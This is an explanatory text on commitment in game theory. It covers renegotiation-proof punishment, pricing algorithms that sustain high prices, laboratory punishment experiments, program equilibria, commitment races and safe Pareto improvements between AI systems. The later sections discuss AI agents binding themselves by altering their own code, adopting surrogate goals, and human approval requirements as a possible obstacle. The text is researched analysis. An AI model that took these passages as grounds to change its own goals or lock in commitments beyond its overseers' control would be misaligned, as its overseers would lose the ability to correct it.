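Subgame perfection rules out punishments that one player would abandon while the other carries on. But players who can talk might agree to abandon a punishment together. If Ann has defected and both are about to defect forever for 1 a round, she can propose that they go back to cooperating for 3 a round. Bob gains as much as she does by agreeing. If Ann expects this agreement, the threat no longer deters her. The stick-and-carrot plan has the same weakness, because both firms would rather skip the price war.

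Ray (2006), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, uses a game played twice to show how renegotiation can undermine a threat of punishment. In each round the players can get 4 each, 3 each or 1 each by coordinating on one of three actions. The outcomes worth 3 and 1 are equilibria of the single round, but the outcome worth 4 is not, because either player could get 5 by switching actions. The players can still get 4 in the first round if they plan to get 3 in the second when nobody cheats and 1 when somebody does. But if they can talk before the second round, they have no reason to accept 1 when 3 is available, even after someone has cheated. Cheating then goes unpunished, so they can't get 4 in the first round.

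Farrell and Maskin, in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989), and Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray, working separately, proposed the same minimum requirement. A continuation is the play that an equilibrium prescribes after a given history. A subgame perfect equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations is strictly worse for both players than another. Permanent retaliation fails this requirement because both players prefer the continuation in which nobody has cheated.

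Cooperation can be subgame perfect with a different punishment. After Ann defects, she has to cooperate for one round while Bob defects, and then both cooperate again. If she refuses, the punishment starts over. Bob gets 5 in the punishment round instead of the 3 he gets when both cooperate, so he has no reason to skip the punishment.

Ann gains 2 by defecting and loses 3 in the next round, when she gets 0 instead of 3. The threat deters her if 3δ ≥ 2, so δ must be at least 2/3 instead of 1/2. She must also be willing to accept the punishment after defecting. Refusing would get her 1 instead of 0, but it would delay the return to cooperation, so she would lose 3 in the next round. She therefore accepts if δ is at least 1/3, and the threshold for the whole plan remains 2/3.

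A more elaborate punishment brings the threshold back down. In their reply *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) credit van Damme with showing that renegotiation-proof cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is possible for the same discount factors as subgame perfect cooperation. Early notes on the subject had claimed that renegotiation-proof cooperation was impossible. At δ = 1/2, for example, Ann's punishment could be to cooperate while Bob defects for two rounds, then defect while he cooperates for one, after which both cooperate. From the start of the punishment, Ann gets 0, 0, 5 and then 3 in every round, which is worth the same to her as permanent mutual defection. Bob gets 5, 5, 0 and then 3 in every round. At no point would both prefer to skip to another stage of the plan.

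Farrell and Maskin give a general test for patient players. Average payoffs v₁ and v₂ are weakly renegotiation-proof if, for each player i, there is a pair of actions aⁱ with

cᵢ(aⁱ) < vᵢ and gⱼ(aⁱ) ≥ vⱼ,

where cᵢ is the most that player i can get by cheating on its punishment and gⱼ is what the other player gets while punishing. In words, the punishment has to hurt the offender without hurting the punisher. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2017), in *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, found a faulty step in the proof and repaired it.

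The duopoly passes this test too. A firm that has cheated could shut down for a round while its rival produces 12 and earns 144. The offender could instead produce 6 and earn 36, so this plan works only if δ is at least 1/2, compared with 0.28 for the shared price war.

In other cases renegotiation rules out some outcomes that the folk theorem allows. When Farrell and Maskin's quantity-setting firms divide the full monopoly profit, each must get more than a ninth of it. A firm with less would have so little to lose that its rival couldn't punish it and still profit. If firms with identical products compete on price, each must get almost a third. Punishing is harder in that case because the offender can slightly undercut any fixed price that earns the punisher a profit and take nearly all of that profit, so the punisher has to randomize its price.

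### Which definition is right

The weak definition admits too many equilibria. Defection by both players in every round, whatever has happened, satisfies it automatically because that equilibrium has only one continuation. Yet players who can talk would presumably look for something better. Ray adds that a set of payoffs can satisfy the weak definition even though players would reject some of them. If players expect to choose from the set tomorrow, they may be able to support a better outcome today, and then they would no longer settle for some of the payoffs in the set.

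Farrell and Maskin therefore defined a stricter concept. A weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium is strongly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations is worse for both players than another weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. The one-round punishment of Ann meets this definition because no feasible outcome is better for both players than carrying it out. But some games have no such equilibrium, including Farrell and Maskin's model of price competition when firms are patient. They concede that the definition may be too strict, since an equilibrium can fail it because of an alternative that isn't itself believable. In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments*, Baliga and Evans (2000) found that a strongly renegotiation-proof equilibrium always exists if the players are patient and can pay each other large enough sums.

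Bernheim and Ray compared whole sets of equilibria that pass the weak test. One set directly dominates another if both players prefer some equilibrium in the first to some equilibrium in the second. It can also dominate indirectly, through a chain of such comparisons. A set is consistent if it dominates every set that dominates it. The players can then resist a tempting alternative because it is open to the same objection. A consistent set always exists, but Farrell and Maskin doubt that this reasoning would persuade players if the alternative were consistent too.

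David Pearce dropped the weak requirement. In his version, players accept a punishment that hurts them both if every other self-sustaining set of equilibria contains an equilibrium at least as bad for one of them. They understand that cooperation requires some harsh punishment and that if they abandoned this one, they would need another.

These definitions differ in how much force an earlier agreement keeps once the players can reopen it. If it had none, no threat could work, because past defections would never affect later play. At the other extreme, subgame perfection allows past play to bind the players to a future they both dislike. Farrell and Maskin take a middle position, in which past play can determine who suffers but can't make both players accept less than they could have. Peter DeMarzo and Geir Asheim assumed that the original agreement survives as a social norm, which either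 player can insist on restoring at any time. In Asheim's version this can deter renegotiation. If Ann and Bob agree to skip a punishment, Bob can cheat her and then invoke the norm. Neither is then punished, because under the norm both have broken the agreement.

The best definition probably depends on the setting. Two firms whose managers can talk freely resemble Farrell and Maskin's players. Firms that avoid talking for fear of antitrust law may be better at punishing each other, because they cannot easily agree to stop.

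### Do pricing programs learn to punish?

Joseph Harrington's definition of collusion requires a scheme of reward and punishment, so high prices alone do not show that pricing programs collude. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported evidence of such a scheme. They let two Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market, where each could observe only the previous round's prices. Prices settled well above the competitive level. When they forced one program to undercut for a single round, the other also cut its price and both then returned to high prices, a pattern that resembled punishment followed by reward.

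Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs and found the same pattern. Undercutting for one round was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs. They then switched off learning and ran further tests:

- When they forced a program to raise its price instead, its rival also responded with a price cut in 960 of the pairs.
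- They calculated each program's best possible plan against its partner. It would have raised the program's profit by 17.5 percent on average.
- They matched programs with strangers trained in the same way. Average prices fell from about 67 percent of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to about 13 percent.
- Against an opponent that would cooperate until someone undercut it and then punish forever, 77 percent of programs undercut within four rounds.

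Punishing a price increase isn't disqualifying in itself, since a penal code may respond to any departure from the plan. The profitable deviations are a bigger problem, because a threat that leaves them open doesn't deter a player who looks for them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because the programs stop experimenting before they find these deviations. Most of their pairs trained for a fixed time, but five trained until their behaviour settled, as in the original study, and could still have gained 10.4 percent by deviating.

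*Learning to Charge More* explains how this can happen. If both programs happen to keep charging a high price while experimenting, they never learn that undercutting is profitable. The same process can lock in a competitive price. But the paper also gives conditions under which Q-learning programs learn a strategy of permanent retaliation, which is subgame perfect if they are patient enough. The program that participants could use in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* had learned to punish a deviation for one round.

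More advanced programs learn faster but don't punish reliably. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tested soft actor-critic programs, which use neural networks and can choose any price in a range. They took about 50,000 rounds to reach high prices, compared with about a million for Q-learning. Undercutting for one round was unprofitable in 36 percent of tests. In those cases the rival punished for one round, and then both prices rose gradually. When undercutting was profitable, the gain was typically a few hundredths of a percent. Frick did not calculate the best long-run plan against each program, so 36 percent may overstate how often the punishments would deter a determined rival.

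Many simpler programs can't punish, because they track only how much each of their own prices has earned. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, found that most such programs end up at or near competitive prices. The exceptions arose when every seller ran the same version of certain algorithms, and prices fell quickly once sellers used different ones.

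## What people do in laboratory tests of commitment

People can punish a rival, which many simple pricing programs cannot do. In experiments they often punish at their own expense, even when they will face someone else in the next round, so the leader earns less in the laboratory than theory predicts.

### Leaders who hold back

In *Stackelberg Beats Cournot* (2001), Steffen Huck, Wieland Müller and Hans-Theo Normann tested the quantity duopoly in which a leader should produce 12 and a follower 6. *Cournot or Stackelberg competition?* (Hildenbrand, 2010) reports that 134 students took part in the experiment, each playing ten rounds. In some markets one firm moved first, and in others both chose at once. Some students kept the same partner throughout, while others got a new one at random each round.

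When partners changed, leaders produced 10.19 on average and followers 8.32. At those outputs a leader earns about 56, less than the 64 it would earn in the simultaneous equilibrium. The title refers to total output, which was higher when one firm led, and this benefited buyers. Pairs who stayed together competed less intensely.

Followers gave almost exactly their best reply when the leader produced 7 or less. When the leader produced more, they exceeded their best reply by over one unit on average. This punishes the leader at little cost to the follower. A follower facing an output of 12 earns 36 by producing 6 and 35 by producing 7, but the extra unit cuts the leader's profit from 72 to 60.

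### Why followers punish

One explanation is inequality aversion, which Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt modeled in 1999. If π_F and π_L are the two firms' profits, the follower maximizes

π_F − a · max(π_L − π_F, 0) − b · max(π_F − π_L, 0),

where a measures how much it dislikes being behind and b how much it dislikes being ahead. When the leader produces 12, raising the reply from 6 to 7 costs the follower 1 and narrows the gap from 36 to 25, so it is worthwhile if a is above 1/11. Going on to 8 costs another 3 and narrows the gap by 9, so a has to be above 1/3.

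Müller and Tan (2011), in *Who acts more like a game theorist?*, ran a similar experiment over 15 rounds with changing partners. The averages were similar, at 10.37 for leaders and 7.77 for followers. They estimated a at about 0.30 and b at about 0.22. The table shows what a leader could expect based on these estimates.

| Leader's output | Reply of a follower who cares only about profit | Leader's profit | Estimated reply | Leader's profit |
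|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.5 | 59.5 | 7.5 | 66 |
| 8 | 8 | 64 | 8 | 64 |
| 10 | 7 | 70 | 8.2 | 58 |
| 12 | 6 | 72 | 7.4 | 55 |

Against these followers, a leader would earn about 9 more by producing 8 than by producing the 12 that theory prescribes.

Reciprocity is a rival explanation, in which followers respond to how the leader has treated them rather than to the gap itself. The two explanations are hard to separate here because a leader who produces 12 creates the gap deliberately. Müller and Tan also fitted a model of reciprocity, which could account for the same pattern of replies.

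Some followers punish leaders to increase their own later profits. In one version of the experiment, 18 followers stated in every round how they would reply to each possible output. Each follower met the same three leaders repeatedly, so punishing a leader for a high output could discourage that leader from choosing one again. Two followers punished high outputs in round 14 but planned only best replies in round 15, the last. Five others maximized their profit in both rounds, and some still punished in the last round.

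### When either firm could lead

Besides their model in which firms first announce when they will act, Hamilton and Slutsky analysed one in which a firm either commits to an output early, without knowing whether its rival is doing the same, or waits to see what the rival did. They predicted that one firm would commit to an output of 12 and the other would wait and produce 6. Both firms committing to 8 is also an equilibrium, but they set it aside because waiting is never worse than committing to 8 and is better if the rival commits to 12.

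Huck, Müller and Normann tested this prediction in *To commit or not to commit* (1999, published in 2002). Thirty students played about 30 rounds with changing partners. Only 24 of 445 markets, or 5.4 percent, ended with one firm leading as predicted. In 64 markets both firms produced 8, and in 43 the follower punished a leader. Students who committed to 12 earned 33 on average, partly because their rivals had sometimes committed too. Those who committed to 8 earned 59, and those who waited earned 54.

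Followers punished more as they gained experience. In the first half of the experiment, they tended to produce slightly less when the leader produced more. In the second half, they produced about 0.44 units more for each extra unit the leader produced. At that rate, if the leader produced 12, the follower would produce about 9.9 and the leader would earn 25, while a leader who produced 8 would earn 63.

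This pattern counts against limited reasoning as the main explanation. People who punish by mistake should do it less with practice. A follower also only has to find the best number in one row of a payoff table, which takes no backward reasoning. Huck and colleagues then simplified the game for another 40 students, who could produce only 6, 8 or 12 units. Choices that fitted no sensible pattern almost disappeared, but the predicted outcome still occurred in only 5 percent of markets.

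Two identical firms may struggle to settle who should lead, so Fonseca, Huck and Normann (2005), in *Playing Cournot although they shouldn't*, gave one firm lower costs. Van Damme and Hurkens's risk-dominance argument implies that this firm should lead and produce 13. The low-cost firm led in only 94 of 300 markets. Low-cost firms that committed early produced 8.99 on average, almost exactly the simultaneous-equilibrium output of 9.

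Followers in this experiment mostly gave their best reply, except to outputs of 12 and 13. They may have resented a gap in earnings less when it came partly from the leader's lower costs. If so, they cared about the source of the gap as well as its size, whereas only its size matters in Fehr and Schmidt's formula. Punishment also explains less of the leaders' restraint here. Caution may explain some of it, since high-cost firms committed early more than half the time, and a low-cost firm that committed to 13 while its rival committed to 8 would earn only 39.

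Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2006), in *Endogenous timing in duopoly*, tested the version in which firms announce their timing before choosing outputs. In theory both firms act early, but with changing partners both did so in 55 percent of markets in the last ten rounds. Leaders in those rounds earned 48.7 on average, and firms that chose at the same time earned about 56. A firm that expected its rival to wait therefore did better by waiting too.

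The theory predicts behavior better when firms set prices, where both gain if one leads. Hildenbrand describes an experiment by Dorothea Kübler and Müller in which median prices matched the leader–follower prediction in the last five rounds with changing partners. In *Endogenous Price Leadership with Asymmetric Costs*, Fonseca (2019) let firms choose when to set their prices, and 40 to 57 percent of observations fitted an equilibrium. But with changing partners, both firms waited in 61 percent of markets, even though either would have gained by leading.

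### Refusing offers and withholding contributions

Werner Güth and two colleagues reported in 1982 that responders in the ultimatum game punish stingy proposers by refusing low offers. Inequality aversion can explain this. Suppose a responder values an offer at its dollar amount minus 0.30 for each dollar by which the proposer's share exceeds her own. She would refuse $1 out of $10, because 1 − 0.30 × 8 is less than the zero she gets by refusing, but would accept $2.

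Second movers also punish selfishness when two people pay for something they share. In *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*, Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009) gave each student 17 tokens to divide between a private account and a shared one that paid both members of a pair. One member gained more from the shared account, and in one version the member who gained less moved first. In the subgame perfect equilibrium of that version, the first mover contributes nothing and the second contributes 15, earning them 1,555 and 1,150 points respectively. In the experiment, first movers averaged 1,269 points and second movers 1,293. Second movers contributed less than the most profitable amount for themselves in about half of the games, usually after the first mover had given two tokens or fewer.

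The prediction was much more accurate in a version where the first mover was predicted to contribute 15 and the second mover nothing. First movers averaged 1,164 points, close to the predicted 1,150. Second movers could have made the result fairer only by rewarding a first mover's contribution at their own expense, which they were mostly unwilling to do. First movers in these experiments therefore had good reason to fear punishment for selfishness but little reason to expect a reward for generosity.

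Moving second can be an advantage even when the order of moves doesn't matter in theory. In *Competing for market shares*, Hörtnagl, Kerschbamer and Stracke (2019) had pairs of students invest to win shares of a prize of 144. The predicted investment was 36 each, whoever moved first. Many first movers invested less, apparently hoping that their partner would do the same and both would save money. Second movers typically took advantage by investing more than the first mover, and they earned considerably more on average than first movers did.

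### Groups and individuals

Boards and committees make many real commitments, and earlier experiments suggested that groups behave more as game theory predicts than individuals do. In games played once, groups offered less in the ultimatum game and were willing to accept less. They also stopped the centipede game sooner.

Müller and Tan found that this can reverse when people play repeatedly. They had groups of three discuss each decision by online chat until they agreed. In duopolies played once, groups and individuals did not differ significantly. Over 15 rounds, however, groups that led produced only 8.41 on average, compared with 10.37 for individuals, and groups that followed punished high outputs harder. Leading and following groups ended up with almost equal profits. (When followers had to state their whole plan in advance, the difference between leaders was smaller and not statistically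 significant.)

Müller and Tan suggest that the number of rounds changes which arguments persuade a group. In a single round, members who want to maximize profit can convince an angry colleague that punishment is pointless. Over many rounds, a member who wants to teach leaders to hold back can side with the angry colleague.

### Wrong theory or wrong payoffs?

A follower who is willing to pay to punish seems to have a credible threat that subgame perfection would rule out. One response is that the theory is fine but the students' tables misdescribed the payoffs, because they listed money and a payoff is supposed to represent everything a player cares about. If the payoffs include the follower's dislike of falling behind, replying to 12 with more than 6 can be its best choice at that point. Backward induction then correctly predicts that the leader will hold back. In Schelling's terms, the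 follower's plan is a warning, not a threat, because the follower would want to carry it out anyway.

Only some followers need to have such preferences. A leader who produces 12 earns 72 if the follower gives the most profitable reply and nothing if the follower also produces 12. If more than one follower in nine would match the leader's output, the leader does better by producing 8 and earning 64.

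But an economist who can choose the payoffs after seeing the behaviour can explain almost anything. The explanation would be more convincing if the same values of a and b worked in different settings, but so far they haven't. Müller and Tan's estimate of a was 0.30 for individuals but 0.63 for groups playing the same game.

The other response is that subgame perfection describes people badly because some of them follow rules instead of re-optimizing. In the 2002 experiment, one student who nearly always waited copied the leader's output in every round but one. In two of the three main sessions, followers at first produced about 8 whatever the leader did. The leader's best output against such followers is also 8, so both firms producing 8 is a Nash equilibrium in monetary payoffs, though it depends on the follower's empty threat to produce 8 even if the leader produces 12. Experience may not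 eliminate this threat, because carrying it out costs the follower only 4, and leaders who expect it stop producing 12, so the follower rarely has to carry it out.

In the last round, punishing can no longer influence later play, so followers who still punish probably care about something besides money. This supports the view that the payoffs were misdescribed. Followers who punish in earlier rounds and then stop in the last one seem to want money, but backward induction still doesn't describe their behavior well. If everyone were known to care only about money, nobody would punish in earlier rounds, because punishing could not change what leaders did later.

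### Playing against computers

Computer opponents could help separate these explanations, since people have less reason to envy a program or resent its intentions. *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a review by Christoph March of 90 experiments with computer players, found that people act more selfishly and rationally with computers than with other people. This suggests people would punish a computer leader less than a human one, so a high output might be more profitable for a computer leader than for a human one.

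In *Rage against the machines*, a large internet experiment, participants played against computer programs without knowing which learning rule each one used. They quickly learned to exploit programs that always gave the best reply to the participant's last move, usually by acting as Stackelberg leaders. Such a program never punishes, so the leader can keep the full advantage.

People may expect different behavior from language models than from other people. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) studied a game in which all players pick a number at the same time and the one closest to a set fraction of the average wins. Participants expected the models to be both rational and cooperative. Because no one moves first in that game, the study doesn't show whether people would give way to a model that had committed to an output of 12 or punish it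 as they punish one another.

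## Commitments that depend on the other side's commitment

A firm bound to produce 12 units does so whatever its rival does. A player can also bind itself to a policy that depends on what the other side has committed to. Suppose Ann and Bob play the earlier prisoner's dilemma once. If Ann binds herself to cooperate whatever Bob does, he defects and gets 5, leaving her with 0. If she binds herself to cooperate only when he is bound to do the same, he has to choose between 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection.

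Conditional commitments may not determine an outcome when both sides make them. If Ann and Bob each promise to copy the other's action, they can keep their promises by both cooperating or by both defecting. If Ann promises to copy Bob and Bob promises to do the opposite of what she does, they cannot both keep their promises. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price $50 below any competitor's, which is impossible because each price would have to be $50 lower than the other.

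### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) avoids the circle by having each player submit a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action. A program is text as well as instructions, so one program can compare the other's text with its own. Ann and Bob can both submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The table shows how this program does against two simpler ones, with Ann's payoff first.

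| | Bob: always cooperate | Bob: always defect | Bob: cooperate with copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: always cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| Ann: always defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Ann: cooperate with copies | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If both submit the copy-checking program, they get 3 each. If Ann switches to any other program, however clever, the texts no longer match, so Bob's program defects and she gets at most 1. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs. There is no circle because neither program has to work out what the other will do. (Both players always defecting is still an equilibrium too.)

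The weakness is that the texts must match exactly. If Bob's program has one extra space, both defect.

One remedy is to look for a proof of what the other program will do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes DupocBot, which defects unless it finds a proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough, even though each needs a proof that the other will cooperate. The reasoning rests on Löb's theorem in logic. If a proof system can show that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, it can prove the statement. A short enough proof that both programs cooperate would lead both to find it and cooperate, so a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length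 applies.

Another remedy is for each program to simulate the other, but if both always did this, the simulations would never end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. If ε is one in ten, a chain of simulations between two such programs runs for ten steps on average, and then both cooperate. A program that always defects would average a payoff of 1.4 against it instead of 3. With three players the simple version fails, because each simulation starts nearly two new ones on average.

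### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai and colleagues extended the idea from programs to other commitment devices, such as advertisements, contracts and lawyers. In their model, a device may respond to the other side's device but not to the action that device produces. Each shop could advertise a posted price and a rule for responding to the rival's posted price. If both post $500 and promise to undercut the rival's posted price by $50, both sell at $450.

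Their commitment folk theorem covers any two-player game with finitely many actions. There is a set of devices for which every feasible pair of payoffs (v₁, v₂) is an equilibrium result as long as, for each player i,

vᵢ ≥ min over σⱼ of max over σᵢ of uᵢ(σᵢ, σⱼ),

where σᵢ and σⱼ are the two players' mixed strategies. The right-hand side is player i's minimax payoff. A pair is feasible if some lottery over the game's outcomes would produce it on average. Players can also decline to commit and just play the game. The theorem allows essentially the same payoffs as the folk theorem for repeated games, but without repetition.

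In one of the paper's examples, each player either fights for a prize or gives it up.

| | Bob fights | Bob gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Ann fights | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| Ann gives up | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Ann and Bob can each guarantee themselves 2 by fighting, but they could average 5 each by tossing a coin for the prize. They can do this without trusting anyone to toss it. Each submits a contract and a sealed number, either 1 or 2. If the contracts differ, both fight. If the contracts are identical, Ann gets the prize when the numbers match and Bob gets it when they don't. Then, if either picks a number at random, both have a one-half chance of winning, whatever number the other picks. Tennenholtz's theorem is narrower because his programs randomize independently, so they sometimes both fight or both give up. With equal payoffs, the most they could average in this game is 3.125 each.

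### Who gets what

If the contract instead uses numbers from 1 to 5 and gives Ann the prize unless they match, she averages 8 and Bob averages 2. He would get no more by refusing, so this is an equilibrium as well. The reverse split and every split in between are also equilibria. Programs can support lopsided results in the prisoner's dilemma too. If the texts match, Ann's program could always cooperate while Bob's defects half the time, which gives her 1.5 and him 4. Both payoffs are above the 1 they would get if either submitted something else.

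Conditional commitment therefore makes good outcomes possible but doesn't determine which one occurs. If Ann submits the contract that favours her and Bob submits the one that favours him, the contracts don't match and the two of them fight. Kalai and colleagues compare the situation to an estate agent's office with an endless supply of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They think talking beforehand would usually solve the problem. Talking helps people find the same contract, but it doesn't remove their disagreement about which one to sign.

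Even an equal lottery may not attract both players. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that players compare an agreement with what they expect to get without it. If each expects the other to back down, neither wants the lottery.

The theorem also assumes that the players know each other's payoffs. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* proves a version for players with private information, using devices that can reveal it conditionally.

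### Commitment races

If one side can bind itself before the other, it doesn't have to settle for an equal contract. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) that this could push AI systems to bind themselves too early. His argument concerns re-optimizing players, agents that care only about the consequences of their choices from now on. Such agents give way to credible threats and make threats whenever they expect the other side to give way. Whoever commits first can therefore largely control what the other does. Being first depends less on timing than on who learns what, because an agent is at a disadvantage once it learns of the other's commitment while still free to respond.

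The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between AI systems, gives a simple case in a 2026 research agenda. Two AIs compete for a resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of it. Each learns what the other has done only after a delay. Suppose that they split the resource equally if neither locks in a demand, and that incompatible demands destroy all of it.

| | Second AI locks in 60 | Second AI stays flexible |
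|---|---|---|
| First AI locks in 60 | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| First AI stays flexible | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

Compared with staying flexible, locking in gains an AI 10 if the other AI is flexible and loses it 40 if the other has also locked in. In the symmetric equilibrium, each locks in with probability 20 percent. Both lock in 4 percent of the time, like Schelling's crossed letters, and each averages 48, less than if neither had been able to commit.

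Commitments can collide even when neither side is greedy. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs resolve early on to punish bullies and only later discover that they define bullying differently. Suppose they are dividing 100 units, and the second AI has no use for more than 50. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of their gains, gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each the same fraction of the most it could hope for, gives the first about 67 and the second about 33. If each AI has adopted the rule that favours it, each sees the other's "fair" demand as bullying, and they fight.

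The argument needs four premises:

1. Agents give way to commitments they learn about.
2. They can bind themselves quickly and convincingly.
3. They can do so before they know what the other side has done.
4. Waiting to think costs them more in bargaining power than it gains them in judgement.

Agents could deter others from locking in unfair demands by adopting a policy of not rewarding threats. Suppose an AI considers an equal split of 100 fair and accepts a demand for 60 with a probability just under 5/6. The demand is then worth slightly less than 50 on average, so nobody gains by locking it in. The policy also copes fairly well with honest disagreement. If two AIs each think they deserve 55, each would refuse the other's demand only about 18 percent of the time. But against an AI that has already locked in 60, the policy yields 33 on average, while giving way yields 40. A player free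 to choose again at that point would abandon the policy, so the policy is itself a commitment, and it deters only those who learn of it before binding themselves.

The second premise looks doubtful judging by human experience, where ruinous commitments are fairly rare. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could bind itself by altering its own code, might be harder to retaliate against, and might be less restrained by concern for its reputation. The first point assumes that others can check the code. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, note that checking is a problem when others can't inspect all of the code or when its owner can change it afterwards.

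The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that revisable commitments are enough to deal with the third premise. Each AI could demand 60 but withdraw the demand if it finds that the other has locked in 60 too. The Center's objection is that an opponent that expects the withdrawal can exploit it by locking in an unconditional 60. An AI could instead withdraw only if the other's demand is also revocable. That protects it from exploitation, but the two demands still conflict if the opponent's is unconditional.

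One objection to the fourth premise is that a capable AI would see the danger and wait. Kokotajlo's answer is that the pressure to commit comes before the agent has had time to become wise about it. All the agents would benefit if everyone thought for longer, but each benefits from committing sooner. In the 60 percent case, though, an AI does better by staying flexible if it thinks the chance that the other has already locked in is above one in five. It could also work out its own policy before finding out what others have committed to, since thinking is harmful here mainly when it involves learning about their commitments. Kokotajlo wasn't certain that the problem is a big one. The incentive to commit early is real, but how often agents would act on it depends on how they are built and what they expect of each other.

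### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents who can't agree on a fair division might still agree to make their conflicts less destructive. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, studied players who have representatives play a game for them. They asked whether the players could change the representatives' instructions so that everyone was certain to do at least as well as under the original instructions, without predicting how the representatives would play. They call such a change a safe Pareto improvement.

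In the main example, two countries both want a desert with oil under it. Each can demand it or hold back, and each can send an army or only its leader. A country without an army is helpless against one with an army, so by default both send armies, and if both demand the desert, they go to war. The countries can instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home but treat a clash between leaders as if it were as bad as war.

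| | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the representatives act on | Countries' real payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. The countries now get 1 each instead of −3 whenever they would have gone to war, and all other outcomes stay the same. In the symmetric equilibrium, each demands the desert a quarter of the time, and each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. Each country makes its instruction conditional on the other giving a matching one, and otherwise sends its army to demand the desert. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such arrangements can be program equilibria, provided that the default gives each player at least its minimax payoff.

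Making a clash less harmful helps the two AIs only if they keep acting as if it were as bad as war. Suppose the AIs in the 60 percent case found a way to keep 20 each after a clash. If they took this into account when deciding whether to lock in, each would lock in a third of the time instead of a fifth. They would clash 11 percent of the time, and their average payoff would fall from 48 to 46.7. If they kept acting as if a clash left them with nothing, their average payoff would rise to 48.8.

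The idea is also most fragile here, because an agent that expects conflicting demands to do less damage has a reason to start with a higher demand, much as an insured driver may take less care. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects the other side to take part only if doing so doesn't encourage higher demands, and it regards the exact condition as an open question. Oesterheld and Conitzer also have to assume that representatives ignore strictly dominated actions and play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption could fail if the names of the actions influence what representatives choose.

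Some games have no safe Pareto improvement of the original kind, and deciding whether a game has one is NP-complete under Oesterheld and Conitzer's assumptions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found many more by letting players make payments. In one version of Chicken, both players get −9 if they crash, and their payoffs total 6 in every other outcome. They can agree to play a harmless copy of the game instead and to pay an outsider 24 if the copy ends in a crash, which is the amount they save by avoiding a real one. If each player dares one time in six, an outsider should pay up to 2/3 in advance for the right to that payment, and the players keep this money whatever happens.

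A game can also have several safe Pareto improvements, and the players may disagree about which to adopt. In simulations, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments tended to make this disagreement harder to settle, because players can use them to shift gains from one to the other. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) offers a partial solution, using programs that keep their original demands but, if these would clash, switch to a better outcome that both have proposed. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, this can leave each player at least as well off as if it had given in completely. In the 60 percent case, each would get at least 40.

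Agents may also have to adopt the remedy before they start making demands. One form is a surrogate goal, where an AI comes to care about something harmless so that opponents threaten that instead of what it originally valued. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks this may work only if the AI adopts the goal before making any other bargaining commitments. It also warns that developers could accidentally rule it out, for instance by forbidding an AI to change its goals without human approval and then being unreachable when someone makes a threat.

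## AI agents that can commit

Programs that read each other and AIs that adopt surrogate goals are useful only if the agents can bind themselves and others can check that they have. Suppose the incumbent in the entry game delegates its response to a program that fights every entrant. After entry, the incumbent gets −1 if it lets the program run and 1 if it stops the program and accommodates. The program therefore deters entry only if stopping it would cost the incumbent more than 2, just as the bond had to be larger than 2, and only if the entrant knows this.

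### What could bind a software agent

Publishing the program lets the entrant read it, but the entrant also has to know that the incumbent will run that program. Some computer chips can help through remote attestation. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with a key that the owner can't extract. The entrant then compares this fingerprint with that of the published program. The entrant has to trust the chip's manufacturer, but not the incumbent.

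Attestation shows only what a machine is running now. The owner could still install an update, unplug the machine, or have a second copy with different instructions set the prices. The threat would be binding only if the attested program alone held the password for changing prices and no update could take it away.

Copies weaken commitments in other ways too. An agent can commit itself by deleting its own ability to accommodate, but its owner may be able to restore that ability from a backup. An opponent with a copy of the agent can also practise on it in private. In Schelling's house sale, the buyer could try different prices on a copy of the seller's agent until he found the lowest it would accept.

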